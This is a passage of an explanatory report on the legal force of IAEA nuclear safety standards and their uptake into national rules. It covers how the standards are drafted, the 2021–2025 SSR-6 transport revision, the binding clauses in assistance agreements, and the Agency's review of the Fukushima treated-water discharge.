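# Legal status and national uptake of IAEA nuclear safety standards

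## The IAEA safety standards and the problem of their legal force

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957, and in 1958 the Agency began writing safety standards to protect people and the environment from radiation. The standards cover power stations, research reactors, fuel plants, radioactive waste, transport, and the radiation sources used in hospitals and factories. Rostechnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, counts more than 130 of them. States are not legally required to apply the standards to nuclear activities they run without the Agency's help, but the standards appear in national rules across the world.

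Each member of the Agency has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year. A smaller Board of Governors, which always includes the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, carries out the Agency's functions and appoints a Director General with the Conference's approval. Under the IAEA Statute, the Conference can make recommendations to members, but neither body is a legislature for nuclear safety. The Statute also requires the Agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

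### Safety, security and safeguards

Safety, security and safeguards are separate parts of the Agency's work, despite their similar names. Safety deals with accidents and radiation exposure, such as a cooling pump that fails or a hospital worker who receives too high a dose. Security deals with people who mean harm, such as thieves and saboteurs. Safeguards are checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material or equipment to weapons.

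Safety and security can pull against each other, since a locked door that keeps an intruder out may also keep a worker in, and the IAEA asks states to design the two kinds of measure together. It nevertheless publishes its security guidance as a separate series. That work has its own history, which ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames, in *International law and nuclear energy* (1995), traced to a set of recommendations of 1972 on the physical protection of nuclear material. (All three were IAEA officials, and ElBaradei later became Director General.)

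Safeguards differ from the safety standards mainly in their legal footing. The Statute treats the two almost alike, applying both to activities that the Agency assists and to other activities when states request it. The difference arose with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. No treaty obliges states to accept the safety standards as a whole. The familiar image of IAEA inspectors counting uranium therefore comes from safeguards, and is a poor guide to how the Agency works on safety. The Director General's statement to the Board in June 2026 addressed the two subjects separately (IAEA, 2026). He warned of the danger of accidents after attacks on nuclear facilities, and he reported on safeguards in Iran, where the Agency had stopped all verification in the field that February.

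### Fundamentals, requirements and guides

The safety standards have three tiers. The top tier is a single short volume, the Safety Fundamentals, which the IAEA published in 2006. It sets out one objective, "to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionizing radiation", and ten principles that follow from it.

The middle tier, the Safety Requirements, turns the principles into conditions that facilities, operators and governments have to meet, typically expressed with "shall". The IAEA's plan of the series has fourteen volumes at this level. Seven apply to all facilities and activities and cover matters such as the legal framework, management, radiation protection and emergency response. The other seven cover particular subjects, including the design of nuclear power plants, their operation, and the transport of radioactive material (SSR-6).

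The remaining volumes, which make up most of the series, are Safety Guides. They contain recommendations, phrased with "should", on how to comply with the requirements. Under the IAEA's definition, these recommendations express a consensus that it is necessary to take the measures in question "or equivalent alternative measures". That clause is important for national practice because it lets a state accept a requirement in full and meet it through different but equivalent measures.

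One requirement and its guide show how the two kinds of document differ in role. Requirement 12 of the volume on operating nuclear power plants, quoted in an IAEA (2025) table of comments on a draft guide, states that the operating organisation shall carry out systematic safety assessments throughout the plant's working life. In doing so, it must follow the regulator's requirements and take account of operating experience and significant new information. The requirement does not specify how often the operator must assess the plant or what a full assessment contains.

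Those details are in a Safety Guide, IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). It describes a comprehensive review of everything important to a plant's safety, which the operator repeats at regular intervals, "typically every ten years". Such reviews are needed because plants last for decades while knowledge advances. The guide notes that standards, operating practice and technology have changed since the first commercial reactors of the 1950s. A plant that complies with every rule in force when it opened may still fall short of what engineers would now ask for. According to a later IAEA draft revision of the guide, the reviewers compare the plant's design and operation with current standards, and assess the cumulative effect of ageing and of all modifications since the last review. Routine inspections, which tend to cover one system or one event at a time, continue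 between these reviews and during them.

Guides can be very detailed. The comments on the draft revision include the question of how to time reviews at a plant whose reactor modules enter service one after another. Drafters deliberately keep such details out of the requirements. In 2025, a reviewer of a draft requirements text found the phrase "other requirements" too broad and proposed naming production goals and financial constraints as examples of pressures that must not compromise safety. The drafter kept the original wording, explaining in the IAEA (2025) table of comments that this was a requirements document and the guide would supply the details.

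In an IAEA requirement, "shall" marks a condition that a facility or a government has to satisfy in order to meet the standard. It does not establish whether anyone has a legal duty to meet the standard. Readers used to domestic law can easily misread the word, because in an act of parliament it normally creates a duty backed by a court or an inspector. The guides complicate matters slightly because they often restate a requirement before building on it. For instance, one paragraph of IAEA's *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) first recalls that the operator "is required to" define the functions that safe operation needs, and then adds new advice that it "should" decide which of them to perform on the site.

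Many of the requirements also do not specify who must meet them, on the understanding that the appropriate parties will take responsibility. A government that wants to use the text as law therefore has to decide who is responsible for each requirement. The IAEA wrote many of the standards, especially those on planning and design, mainly for new facilities. It accepts that some older plants may not fully meet them and lets each state decide how to apply them to those plants.

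### Operator, regulator and legislature

The standards are based on the assumption that, within each country, prime responsibility for safety lies with the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the facility. The operator employs the staff, maintains the equipment and is the only party able to work that equipment at any hour. International rules and government licensing do not transfer this responsibility to the IAEA or the government.

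The regulator, the national authority that oversees the operator, writes detailed regulations, assesses the operator's safety case, grants or refuses a licence, and inspects the facility afterwards. A licence is legal permission to build or run a facility, normally with conditions, and an operator that breaks those conditions risks penalties or losing the licence. IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* calls for a regulator that is "legally based, independent, fully resourced and technically competent". Independence matters because the regulator's own government often wants the electricity and may own the plant.

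The legislature provides the legal basis by passing an act that forbids anyone to run a nuclear facility without a licence, sets up the regulator, and gives inspectors powers of entry and enforcement. A country can use an IAEA standard in the act, in the regulator's regulations, in the conditions of an individual licence, or in official guidance. Here, "uptake" means any such use of all or part of a standard.

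If a regulator writes a ten-yearly periodic safety review into its regulations, an operator that fails to carry one out breaks national law, and the regulator can act against it. The legal force comes entirely from the national regulation, and the legal status of the IAEA guide does not change. A neighbouring country whose regulator has made no such rule can omit the review without breaching any legal obligation.

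### Treaty duties, standards and political commitments

States make promises about nuclear safety in several forms, which have different legal consequences. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and those that ignore their duties under it break international law. The main treaty for power plants is the Convention on Nuclear Safety (hereafter the Convention), whose parties report to one another on the safety of their plants. It had 96 parties by mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

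A non-binding standard, which lawyers often class as soft law, creates no duty of this sort. It has no legal effect until a state adopts it or another instrument makes it binding. The IAEA's wording on this point has been consistent. *Fundamental Safety Principles*, the volume at the top of the IAEA's hierarchy of standards, calls it "desirable" that all states adhere to the principles but leaves states to adopt them "at their own discretion" for their own activities.

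A political commitment lies somewhere in between. Governments jointly announce that they will do something, but choose a form that creates no legal duty. Unlike with a standard, identifiable governments have given their word, so others can reproach them for breaking it, though no court can hold them to it. The Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety of 2015 is an example.

In practice, a government may deal with all of these at once. When the United Arab Emirates presented its report under the Convention in April 2026, it highlighted its alignment with the IAEA safety standards and its use of the principles of the Vienna Declaration, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026). The UAE was legally obliged to the other parties to submit the report, but not to follow the standards or the principles.

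Legal force also does not guarantee compliance. The Convention requires its parties to submit national reports, but thirteen submitted none for the 2026 Review Meeting, according to the meeting's *Summary Report* (2026). Eleven others, including China, submitted theirs late. Most of the thirteen, including Benin, Mali and Lebanon, have no nuclear power plants, so the missing reports reveal little about reactor safety. They do show that a legal duty can go unmet even while governments follow non-binding texts.

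### Optional texts in wide use

States have accepted binding safety standards elsewhere. ElBaradei and his co-authors noted that the standards of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, are mandatory, while the safety work of the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of the mostly rich countries in the OECD, is advisory. The IAEA's standards are mandatory for activities that the Agency assists and advisory for everything else. The three officials observed in 1995 that governments in general were "not yet willing" to make the power plant standards binding, but that national regulators used them widely.

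The position had hardly changed a generation later. In his 2022 foreword to the IAEA's *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants*, Director General Rafael Mariano Grossi wrote that the standards are "not legally binding on Member States" but are "widely applied", and that the "vast majority" of members had adopted them for use in national regulations. The foreword does not say how many members had done so, and it comes from the organisation that writes the standards. It also does not specify whether "adopted" means copying a requirement word for word or consulting it and then writing something else.

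Other evidence confirms that the standards carry weight in countries with long nuclear experience. The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses them as a benchmark for its own safety principles, and its *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* explains that countries use them in different ways. Foreign experts whom China invited to review its regulatory system advised it to improve how it updates its rules so that they match the latest IAEA standards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. In Japan, an IAEA team found no "non-compliance" with the standards on its fourth review since the release of treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi plant began, according to the industry association JAIF. That term implies an obligation, although states are free to ignore the standards. These are only three countries,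 and all have reasons to want a good name abroad, so they cannot establish how deep the uptake goes elsewhere, but they do suggest that the standards are more than advice.

This raises the question of how texts with so little formal force have so much effect, and how much of that effect is real. The standards influence practice in several ways. The Agency attaches conditions to its assistance under Article III.A.6 of the Statute, international transport rules incorporate SSR-6, and parties to the Convention review one another's reports. Foreign regulators also measure a state's system against the standards at that state's invitation, and national legislatures and regulators write the standards into their own rules.

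## How a safety standard is drafted, approved and revised

National regulators do not have to follow a published IAEA safety standard, but many of them helped write it. The Agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, manage the drafting. Committees of officials from member states approve the text at each main stage, and every member state can comment on it. The IAEA manual *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) sets out fourteen steps from the first proposal to publication.

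### From proposal to publication

A technical officer, the staff member responsible for the text, first writes a proposal explaining why the Agency needs a new or revised standard (Step 1). An internal committee checks the proposal (Step 2), and one or more committees of national experts on the subject review it (Step 3). The Commission on Safety Standards, a body of senior national regulators that oversees the whole series, then decides whether the work should go ahead (Step 4).

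The technical officer next brings in outside experts to help write the draft (Step 5). They come from regulators, industry and other interested parties in member states, according to *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards*, a training course by IAEA official Nikolaki (2025). After another internal check (Step 6), the subject committees decide whether the draft is good enough to send to governments (Step 7). If two committees want incompatible changes, their chairs try to resolve the conflict. If they cannot, the draft goes back to the Secretariat.

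At Step 8, the Agency sends the draft to all member states with a note verbale (a formal diplomatic letter) and normally gives them 120 days to respond. It expects each government to consult interested parties at home and return a single set of comments. At Step 9, the technical officer lists every comment in a table and revises the draft. If a comment from an observer organisation conflicts with one from a member state, the state's comment takes precedence under the manual.

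The scope for changes narrows from this point, and a state that first reads the draft closely now has missed its best chance to alter the substance. In a further internal review (Step 10), a standards specialist on the Agency's staff checks the revised draft for errors and unclear terms, and rewords or deletes statements likely to have "adverse political, financial or other consequences for the IAEA". The subject committees then check how the officer has dealt with the states' comments (Step 11), and under the manual they are not expected to raise new ones. The Commission endorses the text while editors finish it (Step 12), and is not expected to make new technical comments either.

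Final approval depends on the tier. Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements go to the Board of Governors (Step 13), which can approve them or send them back. Safety Guides do not need Board approval; the Director General issues them on his own authority after the Commission has judged them suitable. Publication is Step 14. Nikolaki reported in March 2025 that about a fifth of the published standards were under revision.

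### Who sits on the committees and who pays

Five committees cover nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport, and emergency preparedness. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, any member state may nominate a senior representative to each. Representatives are supposed to consult within their own countries and present a national view. Each committee normally meets twice a year for up to five working days, and holds its meetings in English.

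Tonhauser, then head of the Agency's nuclear and treaty law section, recalled in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) that the Agency's leadership originally chose a limited number of committee members for their technical competence. It later invited all member states to nominate members, to encourage wider adherence to the standards. By 2009 the transport committee had more than 120 members, and the others had about 35 each. Lawyers took no part in the process.

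Under IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards*, the Director General appoints the Commission's members for four years from officials whom states nominate, taking regional balance into account. The Commission also settles disputes that the committees refer to it.

States normally pay for their own representatives on all these bodies, although the Agency can make exceptions for the subject committees. A state that wanted a seat at every session of the five committees would have to fund up to ten weeks of meetings a year, in addition to the time its staff spent reading drafts. A state may instead name a "corresponding member", who receives all the documents and can comment in writing but does not generally attend. This keeps poorer states informed, but they are generally absent when others negotiate wording.

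The committees adopt standards by consensus, according to Tonhauser, and their terms of reference contain no voting procedure. In practice, a draft that is not approved goes back for revision or the project ends. Consensus does not require the drafters to accept every comment. The comment tables have a column for rejected proposals and another for the reasons, so a lone objector may receive only an explanation, although an objection with wider support is harder to dismiss.

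These arrangements favour states with large nuclear programmes. Their regulators employ specialists who can write a detailed amendment and defend it over several meetings. They also have more reason to bring a draft close to their existing rules, because any gap may later force them to rewrite regulations or explain the difference to foreign reviewers. Showing that a particular state had succeeded would require comparing its proposals with the final text.

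### The revision of SSR-6, 2021 to 2025

The latest revision of the transport regulations, SSR-6, began with a review of the 2018 edition. On 5 November 2021, the Agency sent member states a note verbale inviting them to propose changes. It received more than 300 proposals, according to IAEA's *Explanatory Note Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material (DS543)*. The first of the fourteen steps, the written proposal for a revision, followed in July 2022.

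Most of the dates below come from *Introduction to the International Atomic Energy Agency's "Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material"* (Giantelli, 2025), a presentation by an official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She gave it in August 2025, so her dates for the Board were forecasts. The publication date comes from *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (WNTI, 2025), an article by the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry association. The minimum times come from the Agency's manual.

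| Step | Action | Minimum time | SSR-6 (Rev. 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Staff write the proposal | 1 month | July to 18 August 2022 |
| 2 | Internal committee checks it | 2 weeks | 11 to 18 August 2022 |
| 3 | Subject committees review it | 3 months | 26 August to 2 December 2022 |
| 4 | Commission approves it | 2.5 months | 23 March to 23 May 2023 |
| 5 | Staff and experts write the draft | 2 to 12 months | December 2022 to 24 July 2023 |
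| 6 | Internal committee checks the draft | 1 month | 24 July to 24 August 2023 |
| 7 | Subject committees clear it for comment | 3 months | 31 August to December 2023 |
| 8 | Member states comment | 5 to 7 months | December 2023 to May 2024 |
| 9 | Staff answer comments and revise | 1 month | April to July 2024 |
| 10 | Second internal review | 2 months | July to August 2024 |
| 11 | Subject committees approve the revised draft | 2 months | September to December 2024 |
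| 12 | Editing and endorsement by the Commission | 4 months | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| 13 | Board of Governors approves | 3.5 months | June to September 2025 (forecast) |
| 14 | Publication | 1 month | December 2025 |

The minimum times add up to about two years and seven months for a Safety Requirements volume. The revision of SSR-6 took almost three and a half years from the start of Step 1, and just over four from the note verbale. Drafting began in December 2022, five months before the Commission approved the proposal, and the revision would have taken longer if each step had started only after the previous one finished. IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2023) also assigned the revision to an unusually large number of committees, namely all five subject committees and the separate committee for nuclear security guidance.

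Discussion of the basics sometimes continued past the point where the manual says it should stop. At Step 11, France's representative on the radiation committee proposed changing the format of the whole text to match the other Safety Requirements, according to the comment table in IAEA's *Draft Safety Requirements* (2024). The transport committee gave its last approval in May 2025 under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a member objects.

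Giantelli also listed where the original proposals came from. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), which is not a state, submitted the most, with 79 of the 306. France submitted 70, so the two accounted for nearly half. Only sixteen states appear on the list, including one from Africa (Morocco) and none from Latin America. The size of a country's nuclear programme does not fully explain the pattern, since Switzerland made 28 proposals and the United States six. The figures suggest that the initial agenda came from a small group, even though the process was open to every member state.

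### The influence of industry

Industry bodies take part in the subject committees as observers, and the Agency admits them case by case. The transport committee's March 2025 membership list (IAEA, 2025) includes WNTI, the World Nuclear Association, the airline association IATA, and a group representing producers of radioactive sources. Other observers come from UN agencies and the international federation of airline pilots. The list includes no environmental or patients' organisations.

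Observers can propose changes, comment on drafts and join technical discussions, but only members can approve a text. WNTI, an observer, takes part in all the activities of the transport committee and its expert groups, according to WNTI's *About TRANSSC*. It also collects its own members' views before meetings. In September 2025, it asked them for comments on new drafts five days before the Agency's own deadline, according to WNTI's *The Drafts Safety Standards have been posted for TRANSSC Review* (2025).

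When the new SSR-6 appeared, Pierre Malésys, a WNTI consultant who had worked on it, wrote in WNTI's article that the drafters had accepted "a significant number" of the institute's proposals. He added that no proposal WNTI considered inappropriate had been accepted, whether it came from a state or an international organisation. If the second claim is accurate, it suggests that industry could help to block changes as well as promote them.

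Malésys gives an example of this influence. In 1994 he presented a paper on the difficulty of transporting certain radioactive waste whose dose rate was above the regulatory limit. The paper led to no change at the time. WNTI's members raised the problem again shortly before the latest review, and the institute rewrote its proposal several times after discussions with national authorities. The new edition contains a provision for such waste, but it was not WNTI's preferred option, and Malésys described it as very different from the institute's first proposal. Industry seems to have put the problem on the agenda and then negotiated the solution with regulators.

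The general claims warrant caution. WNTI was writing partly for the members who pay for its work, and it had an interest in reporting success. It did not say how many of its 79 proposals the drafters accepted or how many they heavily changed. Some may have been minor wording corrections, and regulators may have wanted others anyway. Rival proposals that failed may also have done so for reasons other than WNTI's opposition. The article also cannot establish whether the changes made transport safer or only cheaper.

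The German nuclear safety organisation GRS has a public page on the revision, *DS543*, which lists tables of comments and responses for five of the steps. A researcher could use them to trace WNTI's later comments and compare how often they were accepted with the rate for countries such as France or Morocco. Until someone does so, WNTI's account is good evidence that it had access to the process and was persistent, but much weaker evidence that it controlled the outcome.

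### Does consensus lower the standard?

Requiring general agreement might limit a rule to what the least ambitious participant will accept, and it can leave hard questions unanswered. The first IAEA meeting Malésys attended, in 1993, was about how to classify material with a low concentration of radioactivity, and it reached no conclusion. In November 2025 the transport committee agreed that the subject needed further work.

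The case for consensus is that a non-binding standard protects people only if states use it. Regulators could leave a stricter text out of their national rules if they thought it unworkable. The IAEA's (2025) long-term plan for the standards, which the Commission approved that May, defends the process partly on these grounds. It describes the standards as an international consensus on "a high level of safety", and calls for stability because states may incorporate them into their regulations. The Commission is not a neutral judge of its own work, but its members know what their agencies can put into practice.

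The SSR-6 regulations cap the amount of each radioactive substance that may travel in a common type of package. New calculations showed that for ten substances the existing figures underestimated the possible dose by more than a factor of ten, according to Giantelli. Australia and Canada objected that the corrected limits would hamper new cancer treatments that use radioactive substances. Canada and the United States later asked the drafters to leave the limits unchanged for six substances that such treatments may use.

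The 2025 edition includes a major revision of the limits, which suggests that influential objectors cannot always block a correction. WNTI's summary mentions no exception for medical substances. It does mention a ten-year transition period, which may have made the change easier to accept, although WNTI does not connect it with the objections. The argument continued in a working group on transporting these medicines, which the committee set up in November 2025, according to WNTI's *IAEA TRANSSC 51 Meeting Report Approved*. The case also complicates the usual picture of a "lowest common" standard, since the resistance came from three countries with experienced regulators and the corrected figures would have relaxed about a third of the limits.

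Delay may be the greater drawback. The Agency had last updated the method behind these limits for the 1996 edition, so figures that were too lenient for some substances and too strict for others stayed in force for decades. The need for consensus probably explains only part of the delay, because someone first had to redo the calculations. But the Commission regards the pace as a problem, and under its long-term plan the time spent on each standard should depend on the subject's novelty, complexity and safety significance.

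## When the standards bind: the Statute and assistance agreements

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA Statute gives the Agency the power to write safety standards and sets the rules on who has to apply them. Under it, a state can be legally required to apply the standards only if it accepts the Agency's help or asks the Agency to apply them. In both cases, the state signs a separate agreement that sets out the details.

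### Article III.A.6 clause by clause

The opening clause authorises the Agency "to establish or adopt" safety standards to protect health and minimise danger to life and property, but it places no duty on the Agency's members. The word "adopt" lets the Agency take over rules written by other bodies. The Agency must consult the United Nations bodies concerned and, where appropriate, work with them. Eight other organisations, including the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, co-sponsored the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals.

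The middle of the sentence allows the Agency to "provide for the application" of the standards to its own operations, and to operations that use materials, services, equipment, facilities or information supplied by the Agency, at its request, or under its control or supervision. This list is broad enough to include both reactor fuel and technical information.

Read literally, this provision gives the Agency another power, because Article III begins "The Agency is authorized". The Agency's lawyers have nevertheless treated it as a duty. ElBaradei and colleagues wrote that the standards "must be applied" to the Agency's operations and to those it assists, and Tonhauser described them as binding on the Agency in both cases. Article XII supports this view for the Agency's own work. It requires inspectors to examine whether the Agency follows its own health and safety measures, and it requires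 the Agency to correct any failure "forthwith".

Tonhauser reads Article III.A.6 as binding the Agency, which may not supply equipment without requiring that its use meet the standards. The recipient state takes on its own duty by signing an agreement with the Agency.

The last clause covers all other nuclear activities. The Agency can apply the standards to an arrangement between states if the parties ask, and to a state's own activities if that state asks. A state has no right under this clause to have the standards applied to a plant in a neighbouring state.

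The negotiators knew that these rules would affect countries unequally. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, wrote in *Atoms for Peace* that the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Soviet Union would probably not ask the Agency for help "in the foreseeable future". Most members had neither nuclear skills nor uranium and would receive much more than they gave. The compulsory rules would therefore apply mainly to the countries with the least nuclear activity rather than to the leading nuclear powers.

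### From application to suspension

Articles XI and XII set out what happens when a state wants the Agency's help with a nuclear project, such as obtaining fuel for a research reactor. The state's application must explain the purpose and extent of the project, and the Agency may send qualified people to examine it on site. The Board of Governors then considers the request, and must take into account, among other matters, "the adequacy of proposed health and safety standards" for storing and handling material and for running the facility. The Board can therefore reject an unsafe project before anything is delivered.

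If the Board approves, the Agency and the state conclude a project agreement. The state has to promise that it will not use the assistance for any military purpose, and that the project will be subject to the "safeguards provided for in article XII". The word "safeguards" is misleading here, because Article XII of the IAEA Statute also contains the Agency's powers over safety. Under it, and to the extent relevant to the project, the Agency can:

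- examine the design of reactors and other specialised equipment, and withhold approval if the design breaches applicable health and safety standards;
- require the state to observe any health and safety measures that the Agency prescribes;
- call for operating records and progress reports;
- send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" as necessary for their checks.

The host state may have its officials accompany the inspectors, as long as this does not delay the inspection. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it immediately and informs all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

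A state that still fails to act within a reasonable time may lose the assistance, and the Board may call for the return of materials and equipment. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference can suspend a state's membership rights for persistent violations by a two-thirds majority. Leaving the Agency does not cancel a state's obligations under a project agreement.

On paper these are strong powers, much stronger than those the Agency has over an ordinary power station, but they are weaker than a national regulator's. The Agency cannot fine an operator, and its main material sanction is to take back what it supplied, so a reactor built with other suppliers' help could keep running.

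### The measures of 1960 and their revision

The Statute did not specify which measures the Agency would prescribe. The Board set them out on 31 March 1960 in IAEA's *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), known as INFCIRC/18. The document defined an "assisted operation" as one that a state undertakes with materials, services, equipment, facilities or information given by or through the Agency under an agreement. It scaled the state's duties to the hazard.

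The system did not cover work with very small quantities of radioactive material and very low doses, or operations to which the Agency made no substantial contribution. For everything else, the state proposed safety standards and the Agency decided whether they were good enough. The state could propose the Agency's own standards or others that were "equally effective", and the document gave states "great latitude" to use their own systems if these were adequate. A state with good national rules could therefore meet a binding obligation without adopting the Agency's text.

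States that did use the Agency's text promised to comply with the basic standards and specialised regulations as far as they were relevant. For the codes of practice, which gave guidance, they promised only to "endeavour" to ensure the recommended conditions, so an assistance agreement did not make all of the Agency's advice mandatory. This distinction is a close forerunner of the present one between "shall" and "should".

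The state had to report each year on anyone who had received a dose above the limits, and on the radioactive waste it had disposed of or released. It had to notify the Agency of any major incident, including any exposure above 12 rem (120 millisieverts), within 48 hours of detection. For more hazardous operations, the Agency could demand details of the design, site and staff training, and require additional safety measures.

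Inspection was much lighter than Article XII might suggest. The Agency could carry out no more than two routine inspections a year, and only of the more hazardous operations. It could visit any operation under the standards after a major incident or on a specific instruction from the Board. The document also left the state responsible for the safety measures and excluded any liability on the Agency's part.

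The Agency issued a revised version, INFCIRC/18/Rev.1, on 1 April 1976, according to the IAEA's page for the document, and retitled it *The Agency's Safety Standards and Measures*. Current assistance agreements refer to this revision, so it still connects the modern safety standards to the Agency's aid.

One example is an agreement in the IAEA registry, apparently for Hong Kong and concluded no earlier than April 1966. It covered technical assistance, which the Agency paid for in full, and was more modest than the supply of a reactor under Article XI. The agreement required the government to apply "all pertinent Agency safety standards" to the operations. The government also had to send the reports described in three provisions of the 1960 document, which covered excessive doses, major incidents and the government's own safety examinations.

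The list left out the yearly statement on radioactive waste and releases. The agreement does not explain why, but the negotiators seem to have chosen the duties that suited the project. They also decided that, "in view of the nature of this project", it needed no safeguards against diversion. Safety obligations could therefore apply to work with no conceivable military use.

### Technical cooperation agreements today

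The Agency now uses a standard contract, the *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*. Under Article II, the government "shall apply" INFCIRC/18/Rev.1 and the applicable safety standards to operations that use the assistance. The duty extends to the standards "as they may be revised from time to time", so a government that signed decades ago has also accepted later editions. The clause on physical protection is weaker, since the government need only "be guided by" the Agency's recommendations on protecting facilities and material from theft or sabotage.

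By 28 November 2024, 146 states had concluded such an agreement, according to an IAEA status list (2024). Greece was the first, in July 1979, and Grenada the most recent. Several of these states have nuclear power plants, including China, Brazil, South Korea and Spain. The signatories also include richer countries such as Ireland, which accepted the standard safety clause in 1990, as shown in the treaty text, *ITS No. 12 of 1990* (Department of Foreign Affairs, Ireland, 1990).

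The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Russia are not on the list. Bechhoefer and Stein had named these four, with the Soviet Union in Russia's place, as unlikely to seek assistance. France, Japan, Germany and India are also missing. Several of the states with the most influence over the content of the standards have therefore never accepted this general obligation to apply them, although some may have made separate agreements for particular projects.

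The safety clause covers only what the Agency assists, so the figure of 146 can easily exaggerate how far the standards bind. If the Agency supplies a radiation source to a cancer hospital, the clause covers the hospital's use of that source, but not a power station elsewhere in the country that the Agency has not assisted. China's signature in 1990 did not make the IAEA standards binding on the Chinese reactor fleet.

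Within these limits the obligation is binding and, unlike most nuclear safety norms, comes with an arbitration procedure. Either side can use it if negotiation fails to resolve a dispute about the agreement. Each appoints one arbitrator, those two choose a chair, and the parties must accept the award as final. If one side refuses to take part in the appointments, the other can ask the UN Secretary-General to make them.

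The Agency could suspend further help more easily than it could take back equipment it has already supplied, such as a machine installed in a hospital. Under the IAEA contract, ownership passes to the government when the goods leave customs, along with full responsibility for their use and disposal.

### Sanctions in practice

There is no well-known case of the Board suspending assistance or recalling equipment because a state broke the safety standards. The prominent findings of non-compliance under the Agency's Statute, including those against Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2005, have all been about safeguards. The Board cut technical aid to North Korea in 1994 and to Iran in 2007, both times over concerns about nuclear weapons. The Agency may still have used its leverage in minor safety disputes, by quietly delaying or changing a project without the dispute reaching the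 Board.

The Agency has probably shown this restraint partly because the penalty is poorly suited to safety. Withdrawing uranium from a government that diverts it to a weapons programme removes at least part of the problem, but cutting off training and measuring equipment to a hospital that handles a radiation source badly could put its staff and patients at greater risk. The Agency has more useful leverage before it approves the assistance, when it can make delivery conditional on better arrangements.

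### Japan's request over the Fukushima water

Japan's discharge of treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi plant falls under the last clause of Article III.A.6, which covers applying the standards to a state's own activities at its request. Water used to cool the damaged reactors had been accumulating in tanks since the 2011 accident. In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to remove most of the radioactive substances, dilute what was left, and release the water into the sea. The treatment cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Japan asked the IAEA to review the plan, and the Agency formed a task force that included experts from China and South Korea.

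The Agency concluded in its July 2023 report that Japan's approach was consistent with the relevant international safety standards. It expected the radiological effect on people and the environment to be negligible. Discharges began on 24 August 2023.

The report left the decision on the discharge to Japan. In his foreword, Director General Grossi called the report "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of the policy. The standards require a government to justify a practice that exposes people to radiation by showing that its benefits outweigh the harm. The Agency regarded this justification as Japan's responsibility. It did not assess the details of Japan's justification because the request for a review came after the government had made its decision. The Agency also did not decide whether another disposal method would have been better.

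China's objections were partly about these limits. It argued that Japan had not shown sea discharge to be the best option, and that the report could not serve as a "green light" for the discharge. It also questioned the long-term reliability of the treatment equipment and complained that the report did not fully reflect the views of the experts involved. When the discharge began, China banned imports of Japanese seafood.

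These objections do not refute the Agency's technical findings, since a plan can satisfy the radiation limits even if a neighbour would have preferred another. But the complaint about scope has some merit. Japan chose when to invite the Agency and agreed the terms of the review with it, and by then the question that mattered most to China had been settled. A favourable review against the standards is good evidence that a discharge is safe, but much weaker evidence that the government consulted its neighbours fairly or compared the alternatives properly.

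In September 2024 China and Japan announced that China and other countries could take part in additional sampling within a framework run by the IAEA. The Agency has kept staff at the site and continued its reviews, the fourth of which found no non-compliance. It has promised to stay involved throughout the discharge, which will take decades, but its review still depends on Japan's consent.

### Could the standards bind as custom?

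International custom can bind states that never signed a treaty containing the same duties. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) describes custom as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the Court looked for consistent conduct by states and a belief among them that the law required it. If most regulators write the IAEA standards into their rules, one could argue that the standards have become custom.

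The argument has some support in the case law. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court treated states' consent to UN General Assembly resolutions as evidence of legal belief, so a non-binding text can help to prove a customary rule. The Court also accepted that state practice need not be perfectly uniform.

The safety standards as a whole, however, lack the second element, a belief in a legal duty. Governments approve them in the Board on the understanding that they are optional for a state's own activities, and it is hard to infer such a belief from conduct that the participants call voluntary. A regulator may copy a requirement because it is sensible, or because writing an original one would cost more. Practice also varies, since states modify the standards and replace some recommended measures with others.

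A few of the IAEA's general principles overlap with duties that states already have under customary law. States must prevent significant harm to their neighbours, and the ICJ held in *Pulp Mills* (2010) that they must assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that may cause serious cross-border harm. These duties bind states whether or not the Agency has published a standard on the subject.

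### The standards as a measure of due diligence

A more promising argument uses the standards as evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Later decisions developed this into a duty of due diligence. A state must take appropriate care to prevent serious cross-border harm, but it does not guarantee that none will occur. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court said that a state must have suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added in 2011 that riskier activities call for greater care, and that the level required may change as knowledge advances.

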